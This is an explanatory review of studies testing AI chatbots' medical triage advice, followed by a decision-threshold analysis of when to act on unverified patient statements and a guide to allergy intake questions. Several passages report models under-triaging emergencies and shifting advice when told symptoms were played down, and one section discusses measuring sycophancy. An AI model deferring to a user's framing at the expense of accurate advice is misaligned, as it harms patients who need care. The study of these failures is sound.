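OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, its consumer health chatbot, on 7 January 2026. Two days later, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues began three days of tests, reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (2026). They wrote 30 medical scenarios in two versions each, making 60 vignettes, or written test cases. One version gave only symptoms and history, and the other added measurements such as vital signs and laboratory results.

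The researchers sent the chatbot 16 versions of each vignette, which produced 960 responses. The versions varied whether the patient was a man or a woman, whether the message described the patient as Black, whether something made it hard to get care, and whether friends or family had played the symptoms down. The chatbot had to choose one of four urgency levels: stay at home, see a doctor in the next few weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department now. Three physicians had set the correct levels using clinical guidelines, and they agreed closely (kappa 0.90). Half of the vignettes had one correct level, and the rest were borderline cases where either of two neighbouring levels was acceptable.

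In borderline cases, the chatbot's advice shifted from its usual level in 8 of 240 responses without the reassuring remark and in 32 of 240 with it, an increase of 10 percentage points. The published odds ratio of 11.7 (95% confidence interval 3.7 to 36.6) can make the effect seem larger than it was. The published ratio comes from a statistical model that allows for differences between cases, while the raw counts give an odds ratio of about 4.5.

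In the study's peer review file, Ramaswamy and colleagues report that 21 of the 40 shifts were towards less urgent care and 19 were towards more urgent care. Eight of the 40 shifts came from messages without the remark, so at least 11 of the 32 that followed the remark made the advice more urgent, the opposite of what one would expect if the chatbot had simply believed the family. The shifts rarely led to unsafe advice, with only 3 of the 480 borderline responses falling below the lowest acceptable level.

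The remark had no significant effect in clear cases. Among cases that needed a doctor within 48 hours or sooner, the chatbot under-triaged 20 of 112 without the remark and 15 of 112 with it. Ramaswamy and colleagues suggest that strong clinical signs protect the chatbot from such influence. They may be right, but this result is weak support because 33 of the 35 under-triaged responses came from two scenarios. In one of them, the chatbot gave the wrong advice so often that the remark could hardly have made it worse.

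Race, gender and obstacles to care had no significant effect either. But a harmful difference by race is still possible, because the odds of under-triage for Black patients could have been anywhere from half to more than seven times those for white patients.

### The two scenarios behind the 52% figure

The study's best-known result is that ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of emergencies. The main test included only two clear emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood caused by a lack of insulin). Each had two versions, with 16 variations of each version, giving 64 responses. After a reviewer questioned the small number of emergencies, the researchers tested four textbook ones, and every response was correct.

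| Emergency | Version | Under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Asthma attack | Symptoms and history only | 15 of 16 |
| Asthma attack | With measurements | 13 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | Symptoms and history only | 0 of 16 |
| Diabetic ketoacidosis | With measurements | 5 of 16 |
| Stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis, torn aorta | Both | 0 of 128 |

Asthma accounts for 28 of the 33 errors. Across all six emergencies the rate falls to 17%, but that figure also depends on which scenarios the researchers chose. They ran the extra tests on 27 January, and OpenAI might have changed the model by then. One reviewer objected that 960 responses are not 960 separate tests if most of the variations make no difference to the answer.

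The asthma failure is still serious. The patient was 36 and had been wheezing for 12 hours, with only partial relief from four uses of an inhaler. In the version with measurements, raised carbon dioxide in the blood suggested that the patient's breathing was beginning to fail. ChatGPT Health usually advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, and several of its explanations cited the patient's ability to speak in full sentences as reassuring. A patient who is playing down symptoms is likely to mention this kind of detail.

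Including measurements made the chatbot's advice worse in the ketoacidosis case but better for minor illness. In the ketoacidosis case, it sent every patient who described only symptoms and history to the emergency department, but it under-triaged 5 of the 16 whose messages included test results. In some of its explanations, it cited normal potassium or kidney function as reassuring. For patients who could safely have stayed at home, it recommended too much care in 95% of responses when it had only their self-report, compared with 34% when it also had measurements.

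A banner linking to a crisis line appeared inconsistently when patients described suicidal thoughts. In one scenario, the patient had also considered a method. The banner appeared in all 16 responses when the message contained no test results, but in none when it included normal laboratory results, which have no bearing on the risk of suicide. The normal results may have interfered with the banner in that scenario. But when the researchers extended the test to seven scenarios involving suicidal thoughts, the banner appeared in only 41 of 224 responses, and neither the severity of the case nor the presence of test results explained the pattern.

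The chatbot's confidence ratings averaged 79% for correct advice and 76% for incorrect advice, and they did not predict accuracy once the researchers adjusted for differences between vignettes.

### Does the answer format explain the failures?

The test messages told ChatGPT Health to use only the information provided, to give the level of urgency as a single letter, and to answer even if it would normally ask questions first. In *Evaluation format, not model capability, drives triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Magrabi and Coiera (2026) argue that this exam-like format produced much of the under-triage. A doctor who wanted to know more would also find it hard to answer with one letter.

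They tested five models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 17 scenarios of their own. In 1,275 trials the models had to answer in the exam format, and in 850 they received messages like those a patient might type and could reply freely. On the same patient-style messages, the models' accuracy was 63.6% in the exam format and 70.1% when they could reply freely. All five models recognised ketoacidosis as an emergency every time.

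Their clearest evidence comes from an asthma case that they gave to each model 25 times with a required letter and 25 times without one. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care 4 times with the letter and 25 times without it. Gemini 3 Flash recommended it 6 and 25 times, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0 and 25 times. Both Claude models correctly recommended it all 50 times. For three of the models, the required letter alone could turn good advice into under-triage.

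The results from the original study's prompts are less favourable to this argument. Fraile Navarro and colleagues took one version each of the asthma and ketoacidosis messages. Both versions left out measurements and included the reassuring remark from friends or family and an obstacle to getting care. They then removed the exam format in two steps. The table shows how many replies both judges, which were also language models, classed as emergency advice.

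| Message | Asthma attack | Diabetic ketoacidosis |
|---|---|---|
| Original, with the exam format | 2 of 5 | 4 of 5 |
| Patient's question, without the format | 1 of 10 | 3 of 10 |
| Patient's details only | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |

Removing the format mostly made the advice less urgent, the opposite of what we would expect if the format were the main cause. Fraile Navarro and colleagues describe these results as dependent on the model and the case, which understates how consistently they point in one direction. The numbers are small, though, and the judges sometimes disagreed sharply. For three of the ketoacidosis replies, one judge saw emergency advice and the other chose the least urgent level, so at least one of them had probably misread the reply or the scale.

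The same researchers also sent two models all 16 variations of the original messages for each emergency. GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care every time, even in the exam format. It had usually failed the rewritten asthma case in the same kind of format, so the wording of a case must matter as well as the format. Claude Opus 4.6 was much more sensitive to the reassuring remark. Adding it reduced the model's emergency recommendations from 5 of 8 to 2 of 8 for the asthma messages, and from 8 of 8 to 1 of 8 for the ketoacidosis messages. This is stronger evidence that reassurance can be dangerous than anything in the ChatGPT Health study, and it comes from clear emergencies, where Ramaswamy and colleagues had found no effect.

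Neither side has measured how often ChatGPT Health under-triages its users. Ramaswamy and colleagues showed that the product repeatedly misjudged one kind of asthma attack under their conditions. The published examples of its written explanations support this finding, because they also recommended prompt assessment instead of emergency care, so the written advice was no better than the letter it chose. But the chatbot wrote those explanations under instructions to choose a letter, and it might have answered differently in an ordinary conversation.

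Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that requiring models to answer with a letter can make some of them look much worse than they are. They could not test ChatGPT Health itself because it was unavailable in their region. According to the original study's log, it was running on a version of GPT-5 mini, not the GPT-5.2 they tested. They also used language models to write their scenarios and judge the free-text answers. The 52% figure should not be used as an estimate of real-world risk, but their reply gives no reason to assume that ChatGPT Health is safe.

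### Hedged, colourful and untidy messages

People also differ in how they describe the same symptoms. In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote 61 messages from fictional cancer patients and 147 health questions from Reddit in nine ways. Some versions sounded uncertain or more dramatic. Others changed or removed the patient's gender, or added typing errors, exclamation marks or extra spaces. Four models answered each message, and the researchers recorded whether the models advised the patient to manage at home, visit a clinician, or get a test or use another medical resource.

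Language models can answer identical messages differently, so the researchers subtracted the variation they saw when they repeated the original message. The table shows the remaining variation, in percentage points, in advice about managing at home.

| Change to the message | Any change in advice | Change towards managing at home | Wrong change towards managing at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colourful language | 12.9 | 6.5 | 5.9 |
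| Uncertain language | 9.8 | 3.0 | 2.3 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 | 1.0 (not significant) | 1.8 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 | 3.6 | 3.1 |
| All lower case | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |

Hedging had an effect, but it seems to have reduced care no more than typing in lower case did, so the models were probably not just treating "I think" as a sign of a milder illness. Gourabathina and colleagues conclude that the models are brittle, meaning their answers change when the wording does, and warn against expecting any particular change of wording to always shift advice in the same direction.

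After most kinds of rewriting, the models were more likely to tell female patients than male patients not to visit a clinician, including when a visit was needed. When the rewriting added extra spaces, errors were about 7% more common for women. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but women were more often wrongly told to manage at home. Similar differences appeared when the researchers removed all mention of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed, so developers can't prevent this kind of bias just by deleting "male" or "female" from a form.

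The study relied heavily on one small model, Llama-3-8B, which rewrote the messages to vary tone and gender and then classified the advice in every response. The researchers checked samples of its work by hand. They counted changes towards less care but did not report changes towards more, so their figures show that rewording sometimes leads to advice that leaves patients without care they need, but not whether it reduces care overall.

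*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up that compared five models with ten physicians, found the opposite tendency. Most of the models recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the cases often made this worse. The models and physicians answered the same questions about original and rewritten cases, and no physician saw more than one version of a case.

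The rewriting was slight. In one example, a woman asks about arms that sometimes hurt when she sneezes, and the colourful version only adds the word "really". Yet colourful language lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by 10.1 percentage points and Qwen2.5-32B's by 15.9. GPT-4o was slightly more accurate than the physicians on the original cases (91.7% against 90.5%), so high accuracy on those cases did not guarantee consistent advice when the wording changed.

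The published figures imply that doctors' accuracy also fell when the language was colourful, by about 5 points, roughly half as much as GPT-4o's. The comparison is imperfect because the physicians' majority verdict on each original case defined the correct answer, which raises their own score on the originals. The researchers also analysed separately the cases in which the majority verdict stayed the same after rewriting. On average across all the rewrites, physicians' accuracy in these cases hardly changed, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6 points, Qwen's by 13.0 and DeepSeek-R1-32B's by 14.2. Selecting these cases was bound to make doctors look steady, but it doesn't explain why the models' answers changed.

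Most differences between men and women in the 2026 study were not significant. The exception was MedGemma-27B, which was less accurate for women when deciding whether a patient needed a visit. The two studies tested different models, so a bias found in one model can't be assumed in another.

Training models to ignore tone completely would be a mistake. A doctor who hears "I think it started on Tuesday" learns that the date may be wrong, and "the worst pain of my life" is a useful description of a headache. When a patient is unsure of a date, a model should be able to take that into account without treating the pain as doubtful too.

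### When details are missing or muddled

Changing a message's tone leaves its facts intact, but real patients also forget dates, use everyday names for illnesses and sometimes conceal things. In *VeriSim*, Mansouri, Marvania and colleagues (2026) built a simulated patient with adjustable levels of six such problems: poor memory, limited medical knowledge, distress, rambling, reluctance to disclose, and fixed ideas picked up online. A second step checked each reply against the patient's medical record and rejected invented facts, so that these problems did not change which illness the patient had.

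Seven open-weight models each interviewed 300 of these patients, first with no communication problems and then with two at once. Every model diagnosed less accurately when the problems were present. Qwen-2.5-72B, the best of them, fell from 84.5% to 69.2%, and Mistral-7B, the weakest, from 58.0% to 33.5%. Conversations grew 34% to 55% longer, so the models gathered more information, but not enough to make up for the lost accuracy. Extra medical training made little difference to the size of the drop. BioMistral-7B, a medical version of Mistral-7B, lost 22.4 points, compared with 24.5 for the original.

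In one case, the model correctly diagnosed a 45-year-old woman's heart attack in six turns when she described her symptoms clearly, but reached a wrong diagnosis after 14 turns when she had trouble remembering and describing them. Mansouri and colleagues attribute 43.6% of failures to irrelevant remarks that misled the model, such as a pneumonia patient's story about a family trip. Another 38.2% involved everyday expressions, such as "sugar problems" for diabetes, that the model never clarified. In the remaining 18.2%, the model settled on a diagnosis too early. A follow-up question could have prevented many of these errors, so they resulted from the models' interviewing as well as the patients' descriptions.

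VeriSim tested diagnosis rather than triage, and a model can get the diagnosis wrong but still send the patient to the right place. The models were also small or fairly old by late-2026 standards. Since the larger ones lost less accuracy, the drop may be smaller in current systems.

Advice does not always become less urgent when patients leave out information. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that their error rates are probably a lower bound, because real users would give the chatbot less complete information than the vignettes did. Fraile Navarro and colleagues reply that patients also misreport symptoms and can answer questions, so the overall effect could raise or lower the error rate. Their own results support this. In the exam-format trials, overall accuracy was 68.0% with structured clinical descriptions, 66.1% with fuller messages in lay language and 61.2% with very short ones, a difference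 that could be due to chance. But for the asthma attack, correct advice rose from 10 of 25 with the structured description to 25 of 25 with the shortest message. The shortest message may have left out details that had led the models to give less urgent advice.

The effect of an omission depends on what the patient leaves out. A patient who doesn't mention being able to speak in full sentences may get more cautious advice, but failing to mention that a headache began suddenly may lead to dangerously lax advice.

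### What people left out in the Oxford trial

The best evidence on how people use chatbots for triage comes from a randomised trial by Bean and colleagues, in which participants often sent incomplete first messages. Participants had to name possible conditions and choose a level of care for scenarios written by doctors. Three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines and trusted websites such as the NHS site. Each of the four groups gave 600 responses.

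The researchers also gave the full scenarios directly to the models, which shows how much was lost once a person was involved.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when given the full scenario | Named one in conversation with a participant | Chose the right level of care when given the full scenario |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

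In their final answers, participants who used a chatbot named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time, and the control group's odds of naming one were 1.76 times as high. Chatbot users chose the right level of care less than 44.2% of the time, about as often as the control group, and all four groups tended to underestimate the urgency.

Omissions can explain only part of the drop in performance. The models' success rate fell from about 95% with the full scenario to about 69% in conversation, partly because participants left things out. The drop between the conversation and participants' final answers was even larger. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants listed at the end, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the chatbots' suggestions at random. Even a chatbot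 that asked perfect questions would therefore need to make its conclusion clear.

Patients can leave out details that matter for triage. In a gallstones scenario, a participant using Command R+ didn't say where the pain was, how bad it was or how often it came, all of which could have pointed to gallstones. In another scenario, two participants told GPT-4o about a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light, which were signs of bleeding around the brain. Only one added that the headache had come on suddenly. GPT-4o correctly advised that participant to seek emergency care, but told the other to lie down in a dark room.

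The missing word "suddenly" probably contributed to the bad advice, since sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed. But the model should still have treated the incomplete message as a possible emergency, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis. Bean and colleagues present the two conversations as an example of inconsistent replies to similar messages. Asking how the headache began would have removed the difference between them.

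One participant appears to have deliberately held back information in order to check the model's suggestions against it later. This leaves the model with less evidence for its first assessment, though it may seem a sensible way to test a chatbot.

When Bean and colleagues replaced the participants with a language model, the simulated patients did better than the people had, choosing the right level of care 57.3% of the time and naming a relevant condition 60.7% of the time. Their results for each scenario only weakly predicted how well people chose the level of care, and did not predict how well people named the condition. This is a reason for caution about VeriSim too, although its simulated patients are deliberately more difficult than these.

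The trial was artificial in that participants were not ill and had every relevant fact in writing. Someone with a real headache may not have noticed how quickly it began, but may be more motivated to describe it fully and follow urgent advice. The models date from 2024, and newer ones might ask better questions.

Data from real patients would help settle how much these differences matter. Before publication, the editors of *Nature Medicine* asked Ramaswamy and colleagues to add any available data on how people use ChatGPT Health, but the researchers had none. A log of real conversations would not be enough, because it would contain only what patients chose to type. To find the omissions, researchers would need a nurse or doctor to take a separate history from the same patients, and would then have to follow those patients to see whether the chatbot's or the clinician's advice was right.

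## When should a system act on a statement it cannot verify?

A system can doubt a statement and still be right to act on it, because the decision depends on how bad each possible mistake would be as well as on how likely the statement is to be true. A doctor who thinks there is a 5% chance that a patient is allergic to a drug may still choose another drug if it works equally well.

A system can't decide what to do from the leading diagnosis alone. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (2025) points out that a 91% chance of cancer calls for a different response than a 54% chance, although cancer is the leading diagnosis in both cases.

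The probability a model states may also differ from the one behind its decisions. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate conversation, for a decision about the same patient. Knowing the decision as well as the stated probability improved predictions of the true diagnosis, so the stated probability had left out some relevant information that the model had picked up. The discrepancy was small for the strongest models.

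### Deriving the threshold

Let p be the probability that a statement is true, F the cost of acting on it if it is false, and M the cost of ignoring it if it is true. Acting on the statement has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and ignoring it has an expected cost of p × M. Acting is therefore better when

(1 − p) × F < p × M

which rearranges to

p > F / (F + M)

Only the ratio of the two harms matters, so any unit will do. The threshold is 50% if the harms are equal, 10% if ignoring a true statement is nine times as bad as acting on a false one, and 90% if acting on a false one is nine times as bad as ignoring a true one. In terms of odds, the system should act when pre-test odds × likelihood ratio is greater than F / M.

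Doctors can use the same rule to decide whether to treat a patient. Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, give the treatment threshold as 1 / (1 + B/H), where B is the net benefit of treating someone who has the disease and H is the net harm of treating someone who doesn't. Replacing B with M and H with F gives the formula above. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* describes two extremes. Clinicians may treat malaria, which can kill quickly, even when it is not very likely, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious lung lesion.

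Putting numbers on the harms of acting and not acting is harder than calculating the threshold from them. According to *Decision-making in the diagnosis of tuberculous meningitis*, researchers have not agreed on how to do this, and the threshold varies with how ill the patient is and how much weight clinicians and patients give to each risk. Djulbegovic and colleagues multiply the harm of treatment by a number that represents the patient's values.

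Keeping values separate from probabilities would help with some of the patients in earlier tests. One simulated patient used by Manoranjan and colleagues argued for a milder diagnosis because the first would be too hard to live with. That concern reflects the patient's values and may be a good reason to discuss treatment differently, but it doesn't make the milder diagnosis more likely.

Djulbegovic and colleagues also warn against counting the same risk in both the probability and the harms. For a reported allergy, M should be the average harm of giving the drug to people who are allergic. If a developer instead averaged the harm over everyone who reports the allergy, most of whom are not allergic, the calculation would count the low chance of a true allergy twice.

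### Checking first

The formula applies when the system must decide at once. Pauker and Kassirer (1980), in *The threshold approach to clinical decision making*, added the option of testing first, which gives two thresholds. The doctor withholds treatment if the probability of disease is below the lower threshold, treats without testing if it is above the upper one, and otherwise tests and follows the result.

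The same reasoning applies to a patient's statement. Suppose a check always gives the right answer and costs K, including any harm from delay. Checking is better than ignoring the statement when K is less than p × M, and better than acting on it when K is less than (1 − p) × F. The system should therefore check when

K / M < p < 1 − K / F

If the check costs too much, no value of p satisfies both conditions, and the simple threshold F / (F + M) applies again.

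Real checks can be wrong, and *Determining the Optimal Sequence of Multiple Tests* gives fuller formulas that include a test's sensitivity, specificity, cost and possible harm. *The therapeutic threshold in clinical decision-making for TB* explains that when a check adds almost no burden, such as one more question, the two thresholds depend only on the original threshold and the check's likelihood ratios. Expressed as odds, the lower threshold is F / M divided by the likelihood ratio of a positive result, and the upper threshold is F / M divided by the likelihood ratio of a negative result. If the odds before asking fall outside that range, the answer cannot change the decision.

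### A reported allergy before an urgent prescription

The costs in this case and the next two are illustrative, and a hospital or developer would have to set its own.

A patient who needs an antibiotic reports a penicillin allergy, and the history suggests about a 5% chance that it is real. If giving penicillin to an allergic patient counts as 100 units of harm, a needless switch might count as 1 for a minor infection that another antibiotic would treat equally well. Switching is then the better choice when the chance of a real allergy is above 1 / 101, or about 1%, so the prescriber should accept the patient's word. A supervised test dose that counts as 2 would be worse than the switch, so it can wait.

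Now suppose the patient has a staphylococcal infection of a heart valve. The usual substitute is less effective, so let the harm of a needless switch be 25. The threshold for switching rises to 20%, and 5% is below it. If a perfect test has a burden of 2, testing is the best option for probabilities between 2% and 92%, so the patient should have the test first.

But a test dose can itself cause a reaction. If a supervised reaction is assigned a harm of 25, the range of allergy probabilities that justify testing narrows to between about 3% and 46%. The patient with a 5% chance of allergy should still have the test, but someone with a 50% chance should get another drug.

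If the patient is so ill that the harm from waiting for the test would be 30, testing is no longer worthwhile. The 20% threshold then applies, so the patient should get penicillin immediately, with staff ready to treat a reaction. A report with a 5% chance of being right can therefore justify avoiding penicillin, testing for the allergy or giving penicillin at once, depending on the circumstances.

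### "This is just my anxiety", with chest pain

Here, acting on the statement means advising the patient to stay at home. If the harm of missing a heart attack or a clot in the lung (F) is 100 and the harm of an unnecessary emergency visit (M) is 2, the threshold is 100 / 102. The system should therefore be at least 98% sure that the symptoms have a harmless cause before it gives that advice.

*Evaluating the Efficacy of the Marburg Heart Score to Triage Patients* states that 12% of emergency department patients with chest pain have acute coronary syndrome. Some of the other 88% have other dangerous conditions, but even if all of them had harmless causes, the odds of a harmless cause would be only 7.3 to 1, and the threshold is 50 to 1. The statement "This is just my anxiety" would need a likelihood ratio of about 6.8 to raise the odds to that threshold. Nobody has measured its ratio, which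 may well be close to 1.

More questions might not be enough either. Suppose a chatbot asks about breathlessness, exertion and previous clots, and reassuring answers have a combined likelihood ratio of 5. At best, the answers would raise the probability of a harmless cause from 88% to 97%, which is still too low to justify staying at home. The chatbot should therefore skip a long interview and tell the patient to get urgent care. A clinician there can check the patient's explanation with an electrocardiogram and blood tests.

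A formal score may not reach the threshold either. In the French study, triage nurses at four hospitals assessed 1,045 patients with the Marburg Heart Score, which needs no test results. Among patients with low scores, 95.6% did not have acute coronary syndrome. But the score's area under the curve was only 0.603, where 0.5 is chance, so the 95.6% figure was probably high mostly because few patients had the condition.

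The calculation would be different in general practice, where *Do guidelines on first impression make sense?* lists muscular, psychological, respiratory and digestive problems as the most common causes of chest pain. If 99% of a group of callers had a harmless cause, staying at home would pass the 98% threshold even if no one mentioned anxiety. A system could then seem right to believe callers who blamed anxiety when it was relying on the base rate, and it would be dangerous for a caller with a previous clot.

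### "I can't be pregnant", before a scan

In *Patient history and physician suspicion accurately exclude pregnancy*, Minnerop, Garra and colleagues (2011) asked 377 women in a US emergency department to rate their chance of being pregnant before they had a test. Twelve percent were pregnant. About 244 women said pregnancy was impossible, and none was pregnant (95% confidence interval up to 1.5%). Among those who said it was possible, 4.7% were pregnant. The likelihood ratio of "impossible" for pregnancy was therefore between 0 and about 0.11.

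This seems to conflict with *Diagnosis of Intrauterine Pregnancy Despite the Presence of Etonogestrel Implant*, which cites evidence that 10% of women with abdominal pain or vaginal bleeding and a positive pregnancy test had denied that they could be pregnant. But that is a share of pregnant women, not of women who deny they could be pregnant. In the study by Minnerop and colleagues, about 74% of the women who weren't pregnant said it was impossible. Combining the two figures gives a likelihood ratio of 0.10 / 0.74, or 0.14, which lowers a 12% chance of pregnancy to 1.8%. That is close to the upper end of the confidence interval, so the two results are roughly compatible. *Ruling out early trimester pregnancy when implementing community-based deworming programs* is less reassuring. It describes conflicting results from questionnaires, including an emergency department study in which no combination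 of answers could exclude pregnancy.

Suppose the woman needs a CT scan of her abdomen. Let the harm of unknowingly scanning a pregnant woman be 50, the harm of needlessly postponing the scan be 5, and the burden of a urine test be 0.5. If no test were available, the threshold would be 50 / 55, or 91%, so a 98% chance that she is right would justify going ahead. If a test is available and we assume it is perfect, she should have it unless she is more than 99% likely to be right. A woman who has had a hysterectomy would pass that threshold and would not need the test.

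The American College of Radiology's *ACR–SPR Practice Parameter for Imaging Pregnant or Potentially Pregnant Patients* follows much the same reasoning without quantifying the burdens and risks. It advises weighing the effort of finding an unsuspected pregnancy against the risk of missing one. Chest X-rays and mammograms need no pregnancy check. Screening should be stricter for some X-ray-guided procedures in the pelvis, which can deliver radiation doses high enough to cause malformations. The guidance also warns that overly worried patients may refuse scans they need, so excessive caution can be harmful here too.

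### Warnings and reassurances

The table shows the thresholds for acting at once, without a check.

| Statement | What acting on it means | Threshold with the illustrative costs |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm allergic to penicillin" (minor infection) | Taking an equally good antibiotic | 1% |
| "I'm allergic to penicillin" (heart valve infection) | Taking a less effective antibiotic | 20% |
| "I can't be pregnant" | Having the CT scan now | 91% |
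| "This is just my anxiety" | Staying at home with chest pain | 98% |

A patient's statement that gives a reason for caution can justify action even when it is probably false, but a statement that gives a reason to withhold care needs strong support. The standards differ because acting on a false statement usually does more harm in the second case. They don't assume that patients are more honest or better informed when they are worried than when they are calm.

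Whether a statement calls for caution depends on the decision it affects, and how alarming it sounds is a poor guide. Joe Riley's belief that he had a rare complication of leukaemia sounded like a warning, but he used it as a reason to refuse treatment. If the belief was false, acting on it would leave a dangerous cancer untreated, so it needed much stronger evidence than a chatbot's report. A reported penicillin allergy can also be a reason against treatment when penicillin is by far the best drug.

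Caution should affect the threshold for acting but not the estimate of p, and some models' estimates may already be too pessimistic. Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, took 4,545 points from intensive care records and made patients' breathing measurements look worse or better by matched amounts. Strong worsening raised a model's estimate of the risk of needing a ventilator by 45.2 percentage points, while equally strong improvement lowered it by 25.6. Some of this difference arose because the estimates had more room to rise than to fall. After adjustment for that, the model still responded more to worsening than to improvement when the change was moderate or strong, but slightly less when it was subtle.

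This result comes from one small open-weight model, Qwen3-8B, which read measurements instead of patients' statements. But if a chatbot exaggerates the risk in the same way, giving it a low threshold for recommending urgent care would add an unintended second margin of safety.

### The cost of always playing safe

The main objection to low thresholds for warnings is that they send too many people to hospital and fill records with false allergies. Most patients with chest pain in French emergency departments already go to the intensive care area, although few have acute coronary syndrome. General practitioners also have to protect patients from unnecessary tests and admissions, which can make patients more preoccupied with their symptoms. In one test, ChatGPT Health recommended too much care for most patients who could have stayed at home, though the answer format was artificial.

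The objection holds for a system that counts only the immediate harm of a missed illness. At a 2% threshold for sending people to hospital, a system could send up to 49 people without the condition for each person who has it. One unnecessary visit may do little harm, but a popular chatbot could cause enough of them to delay care for people who are seriously ill. If crowding raised the harm of each unnecessary visit from 2 to 10, the system would need to be 91% sure, rather than 98%, before accepting "this is just my anxiety."

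False allergy labels need a similar correction, because choosing a drug today and labelling the patient for life are separate decisions. In the minor infection, the harm of a needless switch was 1. Suppose a permanent label would also cause 20 needless switches in later years. If M were still 100, F would be 21 and the threshold about 17%. A patient with a 5% chance of allergy should therefore avoid penicillin today but should not have a confirmed allergy recorded. A referral for testing would keep today's precaution from becoming a permanent label.

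Part of the objection remains, because someone has to decide how much weight to give each kind of error. A developer may fear being sued over a missed heart attack but pay nothing for a needless night in hospital. A threshold based on the developer's costs would then be too cautious for patients. Publishing the weights would at least let clinicians and patients challenge them.

### Measuring whether a model gives the right weight

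A sensible threshold doesn't help much if the model's estimate of p is wrong. Adoption rates measure how often a mistaken belief becomes the leading diagnosis, but not whether the model gives a statement the right weight. A more direct measure would compare the factor by which a statement changes the model's odds to the statement's likelihood ratio in patients.

The test would ask for a probability with and without the statement, in separate conversations that are otherwise identical. Dividing the odds with the statement by the odds without it gives the likelihood ratio that the model has implicitly used. Then:

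weight = log(model's likelihood ratio) / log(likelihood ratio in patients)

A weight of 1 is correct, and a weight of 0 means the statement had no effect on the model's output. A weight above 1 means the output moved too far, and a negative weight means it moved in the wrong direction. If the ratio in patients is 1, the formula can't be used because log(1) is zero, but the model's own ratio should then also be 1.

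In a hypothetical case, four models each estimate a 50% chance that a woman with urinary symptoms has an infection. She then says the symptoms feel just like her previous infections, a statement with a likelihood ratio of about 4 in patients.

| Imaginary model | Estimate after the statement | Model's likelihood ratio | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 1 | 0 |
| B | 60% | 1.5 | 0.3 |
| C | 80% | 4 | 1 |
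| D | 95% | 19 | 2.1 |

All four models could name a urinary infection as the leading diagnosis, so a test that recorded only the diagnosis might not show how they differ. The weight is only as reliable as the study behind it. The true ratio may be 3.3, in which case model D's weight is 2.5.

Separate conversations matter because an earlier estimate can influence a later one. When Zeng and Zhang kept the clinical evidence the same but raised the earlier risk estimate shown to the model from 10% to 90%, its new estimate rose by 26.2 points.

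The closest precedent is *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025), which separates sycophancy from reasonable updating. It measures how much a model's log odds change when an opinion comes from the user and when the same opinion comes from someone else. It also compares the model's final estimate with the one implied by the model's own starting probability and likelihoods. A model can pass this second test and still be wrong about patients, for instance if it consistently treats "this is just anxiety" as strong evidence. The tasks in *BASIL* concerned conversations, morality and social customs rather than medicine.

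They found that when a model normally updated too little, sycophancy could bring it closer to the right answer by accident. A weight of 1 on the new measure might therefore result from poor reasoning combined with sycophancy. Repeating the test with "a patient told her doctor that it feels like her previous infections" would help reveal this, because the evidence would be the same but the user would no longer be the patient.

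The measure also needs well-calibrated probabilities. In *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 for calibration when describing how likely events were, but most of the other models were poorly calibrated. Confidence ratings from 1 to 5 are too crude. Manoranjan and colleagues found that six models gave an average rating of 4.6 to the diagnoses they were least certain of, as measured by the models' internal word probabilities, and 4.9 to those they were most certain of.

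Tests of how a model handles patients' beliefs must include both true and false beliefs. If every belief in a test is false, the likelihood ratio of a patient's belief is 0 and the best strategy is to reject them all. Training a model to do well on such a test could teach it to ignore patients. A test with only true beliefs would instead reward a model for accepting every belief. Llama-3.1-8B often corrected itself when the patient was right, but it adopted correct beliefs only 4.9 percentage points more often than close but wrong ones.

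The mix of true and false beliefs should match the mix found in patients. If women have a 50% chance of a urinary infection before they say that they recognise it, a likelihood ratio of 4 for that statement means that about four will be right for every one who is wrong.

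## How should an intake system ask about, record and pass on what it is told?

An intake system can't weigh "I think I'm allergic to penicillin" without asking what the reaction was, when it happened and who first attributed it to penicillin. It then has to record the answers without making them sound more certain than they were, and pass them to a clinician who may have only a minute to read them.

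### Questions that recover the observation

A few questions are enough to get from the patient's interpretation to the observations behind it.

| Question | A possible answer | What it helps to establish |
|---|---|---|
| What happened when you took it? | "I had a rash on my chest" | Whether the reaction suggests an allergy |
| Do you remember it, or did someone tell you? | "My mum told me" | Whose observation this is |
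| Which medicine was it, and what was it for? | "Amoxicillin, for an ear infection" | Whether another drug or the illness could be to blame |
| How soon did it start, and how old were you? | "The third day. I was about seven" | Whether it was an immediate reaction, and how old it is |
| Did you need treatment? | "No, it just went away" | How serious it seemed at the time |
| Have you taken penicillin since, or had an allergy test? | "Not that I know of" | Whether the question already has an answer |

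These answers also supply the information needed to calculate the PEN-FAST score. The first question should be open, because a list of alarming symptoms can sway the patient's answer. The system should then ask directly about breathing trouble, facial swelling and blisters, because a patient who mentions only a rash may have had these too.

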